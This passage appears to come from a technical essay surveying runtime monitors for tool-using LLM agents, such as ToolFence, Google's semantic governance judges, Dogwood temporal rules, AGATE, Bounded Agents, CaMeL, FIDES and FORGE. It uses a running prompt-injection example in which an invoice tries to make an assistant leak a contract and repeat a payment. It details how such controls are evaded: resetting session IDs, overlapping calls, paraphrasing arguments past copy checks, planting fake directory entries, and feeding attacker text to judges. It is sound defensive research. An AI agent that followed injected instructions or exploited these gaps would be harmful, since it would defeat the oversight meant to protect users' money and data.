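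When a call arrives, a monitor with no language model in it checks that the call matches a permission, that its sensitive arguments have the required values, and that the permission has uses left. *ToolFence* describes the monitor's records as a colored Petri net, a formal model in which tokens carrying data move between states when certain conditions hold. A successful payment uses up the token that authorized it. If a payment times out, the token stays reserved until someone establishes what happened, and this reservation would block call D. This protection comes from the stored count of uses, a form of execution history.

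The first draft can miss a step that the task needs. If no permission covers a call, ToolFence can propose a new one to an isolated judge, a separate model whose prompt contains the user's request and a description of the proposed permission. The description gives the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but omits the arguments' values, so an attacker's text in an email address, for example, wouldn't reach the judge this way. If the judge approves, the agent has to propose the call again and the monitor makes its usual checks.

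The prompt instructs the judge to deny whenever it is unsure. The judge should be at least as strict with a new permission as with a single call, because the permission covers a whole class of future calls. It must also refuse any permission that lets the agent invent a sensitive value such as a recipient or an amount. But it should allow the agent to read data unless doing so plainly serves some other goal.

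### ToolFence's results

ToolFence used GPT-4.1-mini for drafting and judging, and tested four models as agents. The table gives its results for Qwen3-max. MCPTox hides the attacker's instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, ToolFence | Utility, no defense | Utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
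| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

No attack on AgentDojo succeeded with any of the four models, even when the attacker reused a tool from the user's own task, where AgentDojo's tool filter is weakest. The ASB figures are not comparable with Progent's, because ToolFence's tests mixed planted tool results with poisoned memory and used different models.

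On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the team also removed parts of ToolFence one at a time and tried replacing the drafted permissions with a judge that reviews every call.

| Version | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Judge calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| Judge on every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| No checks on argument values | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
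| No new permissions during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |

Removing the argument checks reduced security the most, which supports having policies read arguments. Removing the judge's power to add permissions lowered utility by 8.5 points and left the agent doing worse than with no defense, evidently because the drafted permissions were too narrow for many tasks. Using a judge on every call was nearly as secure as the full system. The gap of 1.9 points is about 15 of the benchmark's 800 cases, so it is weak evidence about which design is safer.

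In a separate experiment on how much each check contributes, the team assembled 285 unauthorized calls and measured how many ToolFence would accept. Checking only the tool let through 89% of them, and also checking the source of the arguments reduced that to 81%. Requiring the call to come at the right stage of the task and within its limit on uses cut it to under 2%. These percentages partly reflect the test set, because the team had added many calls that were out of order or repeated.

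The five calls that got through all came from one AgentDojo task in which the user's request includes the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. ToolFence trusts the request, so it allowed the number. Any policy that derives authority from the request has this weakness, whether a model or a person writes the rules.

AgentLAB shows that an attacker who plants instructions across several records can make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the task. *ToolFence* acknowledges that its judge may then approve permissions that are too broad.

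### Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies use a language model to judge every tool call and have no drafted permissions. They entered public preview on 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A gateway intercepts the response of the agent's model and passes any proposed tool call to a policy engine, where the judge checks that the call fits what the user asked for and complies with rules the company has written in plain English. Google Cloud says the engine evaluates these rules as written, without translating them into a policy language. The judge also receives the list of tools and the chat history.

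If a call fails either check, the engine replaces it with a denial message that includes a reason. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the check against the user's request is on by default, and a company can turn it off. The judge can only allow or deny a call, so a doubtful payment doesn't go to a person for approval.

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes an example from Google that resembles Ana's situation. A finance team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's only rule restricts unreleased quarterly results to addresses inside the company. Google's engine allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document with hidden text that tells it to delete the team's forecasts. The rule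 doesn't mention deletion, but the engine denies the call because the user never asked for the deletion.

A rule about quarterly results needs a judge, because software can't easily tell which emails contain them. Other rules in Google's documentation, such as an $80 limit on refunds, need no judgment. A comparison in Progent or Cedar would enforce that limit the same way every time. A judge's decision can also depend on how the rule is worded. Google Cloud advises companies to state limits directly and avoid phrases such as "Try to avoid".

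Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warned that verdicts may vary because they come from a probabilistic model. She recommended that companies review the verdicts in dry run mode, where the engine logs them without blocking anything, before enforcing them. She also recommended using the policies alongside other controls, and putting facts that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release, in the agent's instructions.

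The engine covers only the traffic that the gateway sends to it. It doesn't support streamed responses, in which the model's output arrives piece by piece, so an agent that uses them may get no verdict. The same happens if the company's configuration leaves out the address of a model the agent calls.

### When to trust a judge

The usual argument for judges is that they cover cases for which nobody wrote a rule. This matters less for harmful calls, because denial by default already stops any call that no rule allows. Progent would have stopped the deletion in Google's example unless a rule allowed it. Judges help more with legitimate calls that the rules failed to anticipate, as the loss of utility in ToolFence's test shows. They also help when permissions are broad. An agent that may email anyone needs some further check on whom it emails, and a company may not have precise rules for each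 task.

The first argument against judges is that their answers can vary. If a judge wrongly allowed 7% of an attacker's attempts, and the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Real attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be well below that. A written rule, by contrast, gives the same answer each time the agent repeats the same call, and engineers can test it before deployment.

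A more serious objection is that the judge may read text that the attacker wrote. Google's judge receives the chat history, which may include the contents of documents the agent has read. When ToolFence's judge reviews a single call, its prompt can include the proposed arguments and a short excerpt from the source of each. Bolt's invoice might say that Bolt processes payments only after receiving a copy of the customer's contract. Call B would then look like part of the job Ana requested, and a judge could reasonably allow it. Progent's recipient rule would still block it, because the rule doesn't consider the reason for sending the email.

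Showing the judge less text reduces this risk. ToolFence does this by leaving out the values when it considers new permissions. With less evidence, the judge can't notice that a particular address looks wrong, so the monitor has to catch that afterwards.

The harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the judge can do. Google's judge can only block calls. The agent still needs permission from the company's ordinary access control, so a fooled judge leaves the company no worse off than having no judge. ToolFence's judge can add permissions, so it may mistakenly allow calls that the drafted rules would have blocked. On ASB, this power raised the attack success rate only from 4.8% to 5.1%, alongside the 8.5-point gain in utility. The AgentLAB results suggest that a patient attacker could exploit it more successfully.

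Companies can also combine the two. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that inspects calls using written rules, a language model and human review. At Ana's company, written rules could set the allowed email recipients and payment sizes. A language model judge could then approve extra file reads, while Ana would review any new recipient or payee.

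## What happened earlier in the session

Calls C and D have the same principal, tool, arguments and user request, so a policy can allow the payment and block the repeat only if it also uses the session's execution history. The theory behind such policies is older than LLM agents. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) models a monitor as a security automaton, a machine that is in one of several states at any moment. Each action the program takes moves the automaton from its current state to a next state, and if an action has no next state, the monitor stops the program.

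Two states are enough to stop call B, which would email the confidential contract to an outside address.

| Current state | Read a confidential file | Email Ana | Email an outside address |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidential file read | Allow, and change state | Allow | Allow |
| Confidential file read | Allow | Allow | Deny |

After the assistant reads the contract, the monitor blocks email to outside addresses but still lets Ana receive her summary. An agent's monitor can refuse a single call instead of ending the run. The state can also include numbers, such as the total paid so far.

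Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only rules whose violation becomes certain at a particular step. It can enforce "no outside email after reading a confidential file" but not "Bolt eventually gets paid," because the payment could always come later. A history rule can therefore prevent a second payment to Bolt, but it can't make the assistant complete the first one.

### Kinds of history rules

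Most history rules are one of five kinds, or a combination of them.

| Kind | Example for Ana's assistant | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|
| Required predecessor | Pay an account only after looking it up in the supplier directory | The accounts looked up |
| Forbidden sequence | Send no outside email after reading a confidential file | Whether the assistant has read one |
| Count | Make at most three payments | The number of payments |
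| Running total | Keep payments below 3,000 euros in all | The sum of the payments |
| Time window | Treat an approval as expired after an hour | The time of each approval |

Kaptein and colleagues give eight sample policies for companies that run agents, and five of them depend on what the agent has already done. One denies access to personal data unless the agent has already run a step that checks for such data. Another gives each external message a score equal to the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed, divided by the scale's maximum. If the contract has level 3 on a scale of 4, every later external email scores 0.75, whatever it contains.

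The engine then combines the scores π₁, π₂ and so on from all the policies into the probability that the action violates at least one:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₖ)

If a second policy gives the same email 0.2, the combined result is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The formula is correct only if the policies' violations are independent. If both scores are higher because of the contract, the formula counts the same risk twice.

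Kaptein and colleagues propose that a monitor keep a short list of values, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether an approval has occurred, and the number of steps, and update them after each step so that it doesn't need to reread the whole session for each call. They say these values contain everything their sample policies need from the path.

One sample policy also needs information from outside the session. A financial company may have to keep its advisory staff's knowledge of pending deals away from its traders. If an advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates work to a trading agent, neither agent's own history shows a violation, so the policy engine has to keep a record shared by both agents. Kaptein and colleagues developed the framework as theory and didn't test it on running agents.

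### A share sale in Dogwood

Dogwood, AgentCore's language for such rules, can express all five kinds. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example for an agent that sells shares. With the action names shortened, the rule is:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"SellShares", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveSale"::response{
    output.approved: true,
    input.shares: context.input.shares,
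    input.stock: context.input.stock,
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

When the agent proposes a sale, the engine searches the session's log for a completed `ApproveSale` call from the past hour. `context.input` refers to the arguments of the proposed sale, while `input` and `output` refer to the arguments and result of the earlier approval. The stock and number of shares must be the same in both calls, and the approval must have returned `true`. The last condition limits the search to events at the same gateway. If the engine finds no match, the rule doesn't apply and the default denial blocks the sale.

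Suppose the agent gets an approval at 10:00 to sell 100 shares of one company. A sale of 100 shares at 10:40 would pass, while a sale of 150 shares or a sale at 11:05 would fail. Two sales of 100 shares, at 10:20 and 10:40, would both pass, because `formerly` checks only that the approval happened and doesn't use it up.

The `since` operator can limit an approval to one use. Write *x*ⱼ for the event at position *j* in the log, *t*ⱼ for its time, and *n* for the position of the current request. The two operators then work as follows:

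- `formerly within W B` is true if some event *x*ⱼ matches *B* and *t*ₙ − *t*ⱼ ≤ *W*.
- `A since within W B` is true if, in addition, *A* has held at every event after *x*ⱼ.

In a one-use rule, *B* is a completed approval and *A* is the condition that the event is not a completed sale. The sale at 10:20 would pass, but the sale at 10:40 would fail because a sale has already been completed since the approval. The agent would need a new approval.

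AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* illustrates this pattern with money transfers and uses an account balance lookup as the approval. The example shows the syntax, but a real approval should come from a tool that asks a person, because an agent that can look up a balance at any time could renew its own approval before every transfer. The share sale rule likewise depends on what the `ApproveSale` tool does before it returns `true`.

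Approvals also need to expire, because long-running agents can keep them after the task that justified them has ended (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Consent Outlives Context*).

Dogwood can also count the matching events in a time window with `count` and add up one of their arguments with `sum`. One of AWS's rules forbids a fourth transfer within five minutes, and another forbids any transfer that would bring the five-minute total to 3,000 or more. Three payments of 900 euros would pass, but a fourth would be blocked because it would bring the total to 3,600. Both rules include the current request, so they stop the call that would break the limit rather than the one after it.

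### Gaps in the session log

These rules depend on what the gateway writes to the log. For each call, it can log three kinds of events:

- a `request` event when the policy allows the call
- a `response` event, which includes the output, when the tool succeeds
- an `error` event when the policy refuses the call or the tool returns an error

A condition matches only the kind of event it names. If a company writes the share sale rule but forgets to permit `ApproveSale`, the gateway refuses each approval and logs it as an error. The response that the rule looks for never appears, so the agent can never sell shares. Refused calls and tool faults also produce the same kind of event with the same fields, so either an attack or a faulty bank connection could trigger a rule that locks out an agent after five errors.

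A rule can accidentally match the call it is deciding. The history includes the current request, so a rule that forbids a transfer if the log contains a transfer `request` would forbid every transfer, including the first. AWS's version, which makes the agent wait a minute between transfers, checks for a `response` instead, because the current call doesn't have one yet.

InfoQ (2026) notes that a policy that works correctly when calls run one after another can fail when they overlap. Suppose a policy checks the log for a completed transfer to tell whether a single-use approval has been used. If the assistant sends two transfers at the same moment, the log contains no completed transfer when the gateway evaluates them, so both can pass. AWS advises developers to wait for one call's response before sending a call that depends on it. A hijacked model may not follow that advice, so the host should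 send such calls one at a time.

The session also needs clear boundaries. Dogwood's rules use only the events logged under one session ID. The software calling the gateway chooses that ID and sends it with each request. If it starts a new session, the history is empty and every count and running total returns to zero. For this reason, AWS says its limit on the number of transfers is not a security control against a determined caller.

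How serious this is for Ana depends on who controls the ID. If the host sets it, a hijacked model that only proposes tool calls can't change it, but an agent that can run code and contact the gateway directly could. A reset can also happen without an attack. A host that opens a new session for each task gives the assistant a fresh allowance with each one, and changing a temporal rule in AgentCore ends the open sessions. A company that wants a daily limit on Ana's payments should track the total under her identity or enforce the limit at the bank.

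A session can include calls by several agents, but each request has to include the token AWS uses to link those calls. AgentCore forwards the token automatically between its own components. If the assistant reaches the summarizing agent through another company's gateway, developers have to add code to forward it. The rules also don't apply to requests between AWS accounts or regions.

### Stopping the second payment

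The simplest way to stop call D is to look for a completed payment with the same account and amount. In Dogwood, the rule could be:

```
forbid(principal, action == Action::"make_payment", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h Action::"make_payment"::response{
    input.account: context.input.account,
    input.amount: context.input.amount,
    eventResource: resource
  }
};
```

If the bank confirms call C, the gateway logs a response, and the rule blocks an identical payment for the next 24 hours, the longest window AWS allows. During that time, the rule would also block payment of a genuine second invoice from Bolt for 900 euros.

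In Ana's session, however, call C timed out. The gateway logs a response only when the tool returns a successful result, so it logs none for call C, even if the bank has moved the money. The rule finds no completed payment and allows call D.

The company could count requests instead and forbid the payment if the log contains an earlier one with the same details. This would block call D. It would also block a retry when the bank never received call C, and Bolt would go unpaid until somebody investigated. The log can't show whether the bank received call C, because only the bank has that information.

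Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the outcome as unknown until the service reports what happened. Meanwhile, the money stays reserved, so the agent can't spend it elsewhere. Cancelling Ana's grant would block a retry but wouldn't recall a payment the bank has already received. Some services can recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice, but they don't necessarily report whether the first attempt succeeded.

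Reservations are also necessary when several agents share an allowance. Suppose Ana authorizes 1,000 euros for one task, and two agents each propose spending 900 euros at nearly the same time. If the monitor checks both proposals against a spending total of zero, it allows both, and the agents spend 1,800 euros. Giving each agent its own 1,000-euro allowance would permit the same overspending. In Zhou and Zhang's example, two purchasing agents that may each buy one item can buy two in total, although the task called for one.

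To prevent this, the monitor should allow a payment only if

*spent* + *reserved* + *amount* ≤ *limit*

and add the amount to *reserved* in the same indivisible step. The agent whose request arrives first reserves 900 euros. The other agent's request would bring the total to 1,800 euros, so the monitor denies it. A confirmed payment then moves from *reserved* to *spent*, and a confirmed failure releases the money. After a timeout, the reservation remains until the bank gives an answer. ToolFence handles a timed-out payment in the same way.

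Each operation also needs an identifier that stays the same when the agent retries. Banks and other services have used such identifiers for years to recognize repeated requests. Zhou and Zhang point out that ordinary software repeats the same request, whereas an agent may change its plan after a timeout. The assistant might split the 900 euros into two payments of 450, or use a different payment tool. A check that compares arguments, or relies on an identifier the payment software derives from them, would treat these as new operations.

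The identifier should therefore represent the purpose of the payment. The host could create one for "pay Bolt's invoice" when the task begins and attach it to every attempt. The model shouldn't create the identifier, because it could produce a new one on each retry. This approach still requires working out which purpose a payment serves, which is easy when the tool requires an invoice number and hard when it accepts any account and amount.

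### Approvals and repeated requests in AGATE

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that keeps separate records of approvals and repeated requests. The monitor records an approval only when the host reports that a person granted it, so a statement in a document that Ana approved a payment has no effect. Each approval applies to one session, one tool and one exact set of arguments. By default, it expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

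If the assistant changes the recipient or the amount, the approval no longer covers the call. A company can also approve a range of calls in advance, with limits on each payment and on the total. If AGATE can't determine the amount of a payment, the advance approval doesn't cover that call.

Exact matching doesn't stop call D, because the approval for call C may have two uses left. AGATE's record of repeated requests covers this case because it groups requests by target instead of by their full arguments. Edits to the same file share a group, as do web requests to the same host and path. For most other tools, the tool's name and the values that identify its target define the group. A second payment to Bolt's account would therefore need another approval even if the amount were different, so splitting the 900 euros in two wouldn't avoid the check. A payment through a different tool would fall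 into a new group, so AGATE wouldn't count it as a repeat.

AGATE counts one use of an approval when it allows the call, before the tool runs, so a failed payment still counts. If AGATE counted only completed payments, the approval would remain available after a timeout.

Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE in simulated business tasks. In one, a file in the agent's memory falsely claimed that the user had permanently approved refunds. When the company had not declared any tools permitted, AGATE denied the refund because nobody had granted an approval. When the company had already permitted the refund tool, the refund didn't need approval, so the false claim didn't affect this check.

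In another task, the agent tried to permanently delete email. AGATE denied the first attempt because it contained text copied from an untrusted source, but the agent rewrote the arguments and a later deletion went through. AGATE's checks on copied data also refused calls in six of 11 harmless file-processing tasks. Zhang and colleagues count refusals rather than attacks prevented, and they say their deployment tests don't measure every mechanism in the design. The tests show that AGATE can intervene at the right moment, but not how much its record of repeated requests adds.

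### Forbidden combinations in Bounded Agents

History rules can also prevent two permitted actions from adding up to a forbidden result. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, assigns each tool an action type, such as reading data or sending it outside the company, and lists the pairs of types that may not occur in the same session. If *H* is the set of types the agent has already used and *X* is the set of forbidden pairs, the monitor denies an action of type *b* when

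{*a*, *b*} ∈ *X* for some *a* ∈ *H*

Forbidding the pair "read" and "send outside" would stop call B, since Ana's assistant has already read the contract. The order of the two actions doesn't matter, so an outside email at the start of the session would block all later reading. Muruaga's system lets the task's declared purpose override particular pairs before the session starts. Without this exception, Ana couldn't ask the assistant to read an invoice and then email Bolt about it.

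Some attacks contain no forbidden pair. For example, the agent could read a secret, write it to a shared file and send a colleague a message about the file. Muruaga's system therefore also accepts ordered lists of three or more types and denies any action that would complete one.

Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if that outcome requires at least one pair in *X*. To produce the outcome, the agent must use both types in the pair. When it proposes the second type, the first is already in *H*, so the monitor denies the call. The proof also requires that the list stay fixed during the session and that the monitor decide calls one at a time. Two overlapping calls could each pass before the other enters *H*, as with the parallel transfers in Dogwood.

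Delegation can't remove these restrictions. As with delegation tokens, an agent that takes over work can lose permissions but not gain them. Both agents' lists of forbidden pairs apply to it, and it inherits the record of how much of the budget the first agent has used.

Muruaga tested the list of pairs on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prewritten attacks on agents. With a complete list, none of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded. With one pair removed, 39.9% did. Another 510 attacks need only one harmful action, such as an unwanted purchase, and 60.4% of them succeeded despite the monitor, because a rule about combinations can't stop an action that is harmful by itself.

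In a test on AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. This measures the monitor separately from the model's ability to resist the attack.

| Type of attack | Success without the monitor | Success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Deleting files or email | 38.6% | 4.0% |
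| Altering records, such as calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The forbidden combinations account for most of the reduction in the first row. The reductions in the other two rows came mainly from comparing each action with the declared purpose of the task, which doesn't need any history. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. The other four deleted files, which the policy allowed because its list of forbidden combinations lacked the pair "read" and "delete".

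With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of user tasks completed under attack fell by 13.9 percentage points across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved sensitive actions. Banking had the largest drop under the strict setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%.

Muruaga also ran Progent, which checks arguments, with hand-written policies on the same model. Both systems had a 0% attack success rate, and Progent completed slightly more tasks. Checks on arguments can be enough on AgentDojo, where many attacks use a recipient or account that the user never mentioned. But the benchmark doesn't count repeats like call D or test what happens when a company's written policies miss an address the attacker can use. Muruaga doesn't provide the files from the Progent runs, so other researchers can't check that half of the comparison directly.

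*Bounded Agents* has the same weakness as Dogwood. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants with full knowledge of the system, and the only one that succeeded split the forbidden combination across two sessions. If Ana's assistant reads the contract today and saves a copy in its notes, tomorrow's session still begins with an empty *H*.

### How much history the benchmarks contain

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, examined whether common benchmarks can test history rules at all. They divide policies into four classes:

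- Action-local policies use only the current call.
- Relational policies compare the call with data from earlier in the session, such as a list of known payees.
- Metric policies also limit how long ago an earlier event may have happened.
- Content-semantic policies judge the meaning of text and lie outside what a monitor of this kind can check.

The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an approval before a certain type of risky action: deleting data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing settings or devices. The rule for deletion is

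□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*))

which means that at every point in the session (□), any destructive action *a* must have an approval somewhere in the past (♦). They gave the rules to MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic whose operators resemble Dogwood's `formerly` and `since`. It then checked recorded sessions from AgentDojo and from STAC, a set of 483 attacks that spread harm across several ordinary-looking steps.

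The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks. They flagged 36 of the 123 AgentDojo sessions with no attack (29.3%). In banking, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless sessions, because attackers and users both want the agent to make payments.

None of the five rules needed history on this data. AgentDojo's 6,899 sessions contain no approvals, so the rules' condition that an approval came earlier is never met. The rules flag every risky type of action, just as a list of keywords would. STAC has something that looks like an approval in six of its 483 cases. In one, the agent calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` before deleting a record. The monitor accepts the call as an approval because of the tool's name, which doesn't establish that a person confirmed anything.

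AgentDojo has no approvals because the user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so the agent cannot propose an action and receive an answer. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations that has no attacks. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded sessions, the user gives permission before the agent changes anything. A benchmark that combined such conversations with AgentDojo's attacks could test whether a monitor accepts a real approval and rejects an action that lacks one.

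None of the benchmarks records when events happened, either, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test three rules with time limits. One rule allows an agent to export data if it received consent within the past 24 hours. MonPoly passed an export made 12 hours after consent and flagged one made 48 hours after. These tests confirm that the rules work as written but don't show how often an agent would break them.

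Two other rules did use the sessions' history. One flags a payment only if the account never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. The other flags an email only if its recipient never appeared in an earlier directory or contact field. The table compares both with the general rules for moving money and sending data.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless sessions flagged |
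|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown account | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any outgoing message or file without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

For payments, false alarms fell from 11 to six of only 25 harmless sessions. Across recordings from all the models in AgentDojo, the payment rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless sessions, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. However, Kekatos and colleagues replayed finished sessions without running an agent, and a flagged session doesn't necessarily mean a live monitor would have ruined the task.

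The payment and email rules also rely on the log, which an attacker can partly write. In one test, each session included an added line that presented the attacker's account or address as an ordinary directory entry. The payment rule accepted 94% of the payments it had previously flagged, and the email rule accepted 99% of the emails.

A stricter version accepts an account or address only if a lookup the agent actually made returned it. With this change, the planted lines had no effect, and the rules flagged the same numbers of attacks and harmless sessions as before. The fix would fail if the attacker controlled the directory or could forge both a lookup and its answer.

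## Where the data in the call came from

A rule that accepts an account number only if a real lookup returned it depends on the number's provenance. Security engineers have tracked provenance in ordinary software since the 1970s, using a technique called information-flow control. The system labels data on arrival, carries the label along whenever a program copies or combines the data, and checks the label before the data leave the system or affect an important action.

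### Integrity, confidentiality and mixed data

Labels record two properties of data, confidentiality and integrity. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes confidentiality as the question "who may observe this data?" and integrity as "what sources influenced this data?" Bolt's invoice has low integrity because an outsider wrote it, but it isn't secret. The contract has high integrity because the company's lawyers wrote it, and only Ana and the legal team may read it.

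When a program or a model combines two pieces of data *x* and *y* into a new value *z*, the result takes the stricter label for each property:

*I*(*z*) = min(*I*(*x*), *I*(*y*))

*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

Here *I* is the integrity level and *R* is the set of people who may read the data. A summary that draws on both documents is therefore untrusted, and only Ana and the legal team may receive it.

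Many policies need only two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, but *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses five. From least to most trusted, they are tool descriptions, results from untrusted tools, results from trusted tools, the user's messages and the system's instructions. Tool descriptions rank lowest because whoever runs a tool server writes its descriptions and could plant instructions in them.

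An untrusted label lets the monitor limit what an invoice can influence without working out whether it contains an attack. The label doesn't mean that the text is malicious, and most invoices are honest.

When the agent proposes a call, the monitor compares the labels with what the call requires. FIDES, a system from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), has two rules, which Palumbo and colleagues summarize as follows:

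- The agent may not make a consequential call, such as a payment, from a context that contains untrusted content.
- The agent may not disclose confidential content to a destination that lacks clearance for it.

Somebody also has to assign each piece of data its first label. One test policy for FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues' monitor, identifies untrusted files by their path. Under such a rule, Bolt's invoice would become trusted as soon as a colleague saved it in an internal folder. A label based on who could have written the content would stay the same after the move.

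### One label for the whole conversation

FIDES's basic version keeps a single label for everything the model has read. Any untrusted or confidential tool result makes the label stricter for the rest of the conversation.

| Latest text the assistant has read | Integrity | Who may receive the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Bolt's invoice | Untrusted | Anyone |
| The contract | Untrusted | Ana and the legal team |

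If the company counts emails and payments as consequential, the monitor now blocks all four calls. Call B, the contract sent to a stranger, breaks both rules. Call A, the summary that Ana asked for, breaks the integrity rule because the assistant has read the invoice.

This seems excessive for call A, but the monitor can't safely make an exception. A language model computes its output from everything in its context, and nobody can reliably tell which passages produced a particular argument. The summary might contain only the facts Ana wanted, or the hidden line might have changed its wording. Asking the model doesn't help, because a hijacked model can give a false answer.

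Searching the arguments for copied text doesn't reliably show where the data came from either, because a model can paraphrase or translate what it has read. Rewritten arguments got past AGATE's check for copied text. The safe assumption is that the output depends on everything the model has read.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes two systems that instead try to measure the influence of outside content on a call. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and checks whether it still proposes the same calls, while AttriGuard changes the outside content and checks whether the calls change. Their results don't establish whether a call is legitimate. For example, Bolt's invoice should influence Ana's payment, because she asked the assistant to pay it.

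The full version of FIDES keeps the conversation's label low by hiding some results from the model:

1. A tool returns a result, and trusted code around the tool labels it.
2. FIDES checks whether adding the result to the conversation would make the conversation's label stricter.
3. If so, FIDES stores the result in a variable, and the model sees only the variable.
4. If not, FIDES adds the result to the conversation as usual.

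The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents. An earlier design hid every tool result from the model. FIDES gives the same security but lets the model read results that don't worsen the label, which may help it plan.

Sometimes the agent needs a fact from inside a variable, for example whether the invoice is overdue. FIDES then allows the variable to be inspected using constrained decoding, which forces a model's output into a fixed form such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer leaves little room for an injected instruction, but an attacker can still influence which answer comes back.

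### A label on each value

CaMeL, a 2025 system, labels each value separately. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one model plans and never reads untrusted content, while a second, quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools.

The planning model reads Ana's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. For her task, the program could look like this:

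```
invoice = read_file("bolt_invoice")
account, amount = ask_quarantined(invoice, "account and amount")
make_payment(account, amount)
summary = ask_quarantined(invoice, "short summary")
send_email("ana@company.example", summary)
```

The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program one line at a time. It stores each value with two tags, *Sources* for where the value came from and *Readers* for who may see it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy function that can inspect the tags of every argument.

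The hidden line in the invoice can't add call B to this program, because the planning model finished writing the program before anything opened the invoice. The line can change only the values that the quarantined model returns. Ana's address came from her request and stays trusted, so call A can go ahead even though the summary is untrusted. The account number came from the invoice, so a policy that requires a trusted account number would stop call C.

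*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the same behavior in a formal model of agent programs. In one example, a quarantined model extracts a recipient from an untrusted email, and the address keeps its untrusted label wherever the program passes it. The theory guarantees that changes to untrusted data cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. Under this guarantee, an attacker could rewrite the whole invoice in Ana's session and the summary would still go to Ana.

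Isolation depends on how tightly the system confines the quarantined model. The one in *SPA* (2026) has no tools and no record of the plan. It receives one objective and its inputs, and must return a single object in a fixed format. That format can include a way to report failure, so the model needn't invent an account number if the invoice lacks one.

Isolation without labels can still leak secrets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a plan in which the quarantined model drafts a reply from an incoming email and the user's private notes. An instruction in the email gets the model to quote the notes, and the plan sends the reply as written. If the interpreter labels the notes as private, the reply is private too, because the model's output is private whenever any of its inputs is. A check at the email tool can then block the reply.

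Labels that follow only the data can miss a leak through the program's choices. Suppose Ana's program contained these lines:

```
if contract_has_penalty:
    send_email("sales@bolt.example", "Please call us")
```

The email's text comes from the planning model and contains nothing from the contract. Bolt still learns whether the contract has a penalty clause, because the email arrives only if there is one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* notes that CaMeL's STRICT mode is designed for this problem. STRICT mode also tags control dependencies, so the email would take on the label of the condition that triggered it.

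The dual-LLM pattern also fails when untrusted data specify the steps themselves, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. In Progent's example, where the agent is asked to do the tasks in Alice's email, a planner that never reads the email can't write the program. Letting the quarantined model choose the steps would remove the guarantee that outside text can't redirect the task.

### FORGE's event graph

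FORGE records an agent's dependencies without changing the agent's design. It builds an event graph in which each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge from event *u* to event *v* means that *v* may depend on *u*. When the model produces a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from every message in the model's input. When a tool runs, FORGE adds an edge from the call to the result.

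For Ana's session, leaving out the other calls, the graph contains these events:

| Event | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | Ana sends her request | None |
| *v*₂ | The assistant calls the tool that reads the invoice | None |
| *v*₃ | The tool returns the invoice | Untrusted |
| *v*₄ | The assistant calls the tool that reads the contract | None |
| *v*₅ | The tool returns the contract | Sensitive |
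| *v*₆ | The assistant proposes call B | To be derived |

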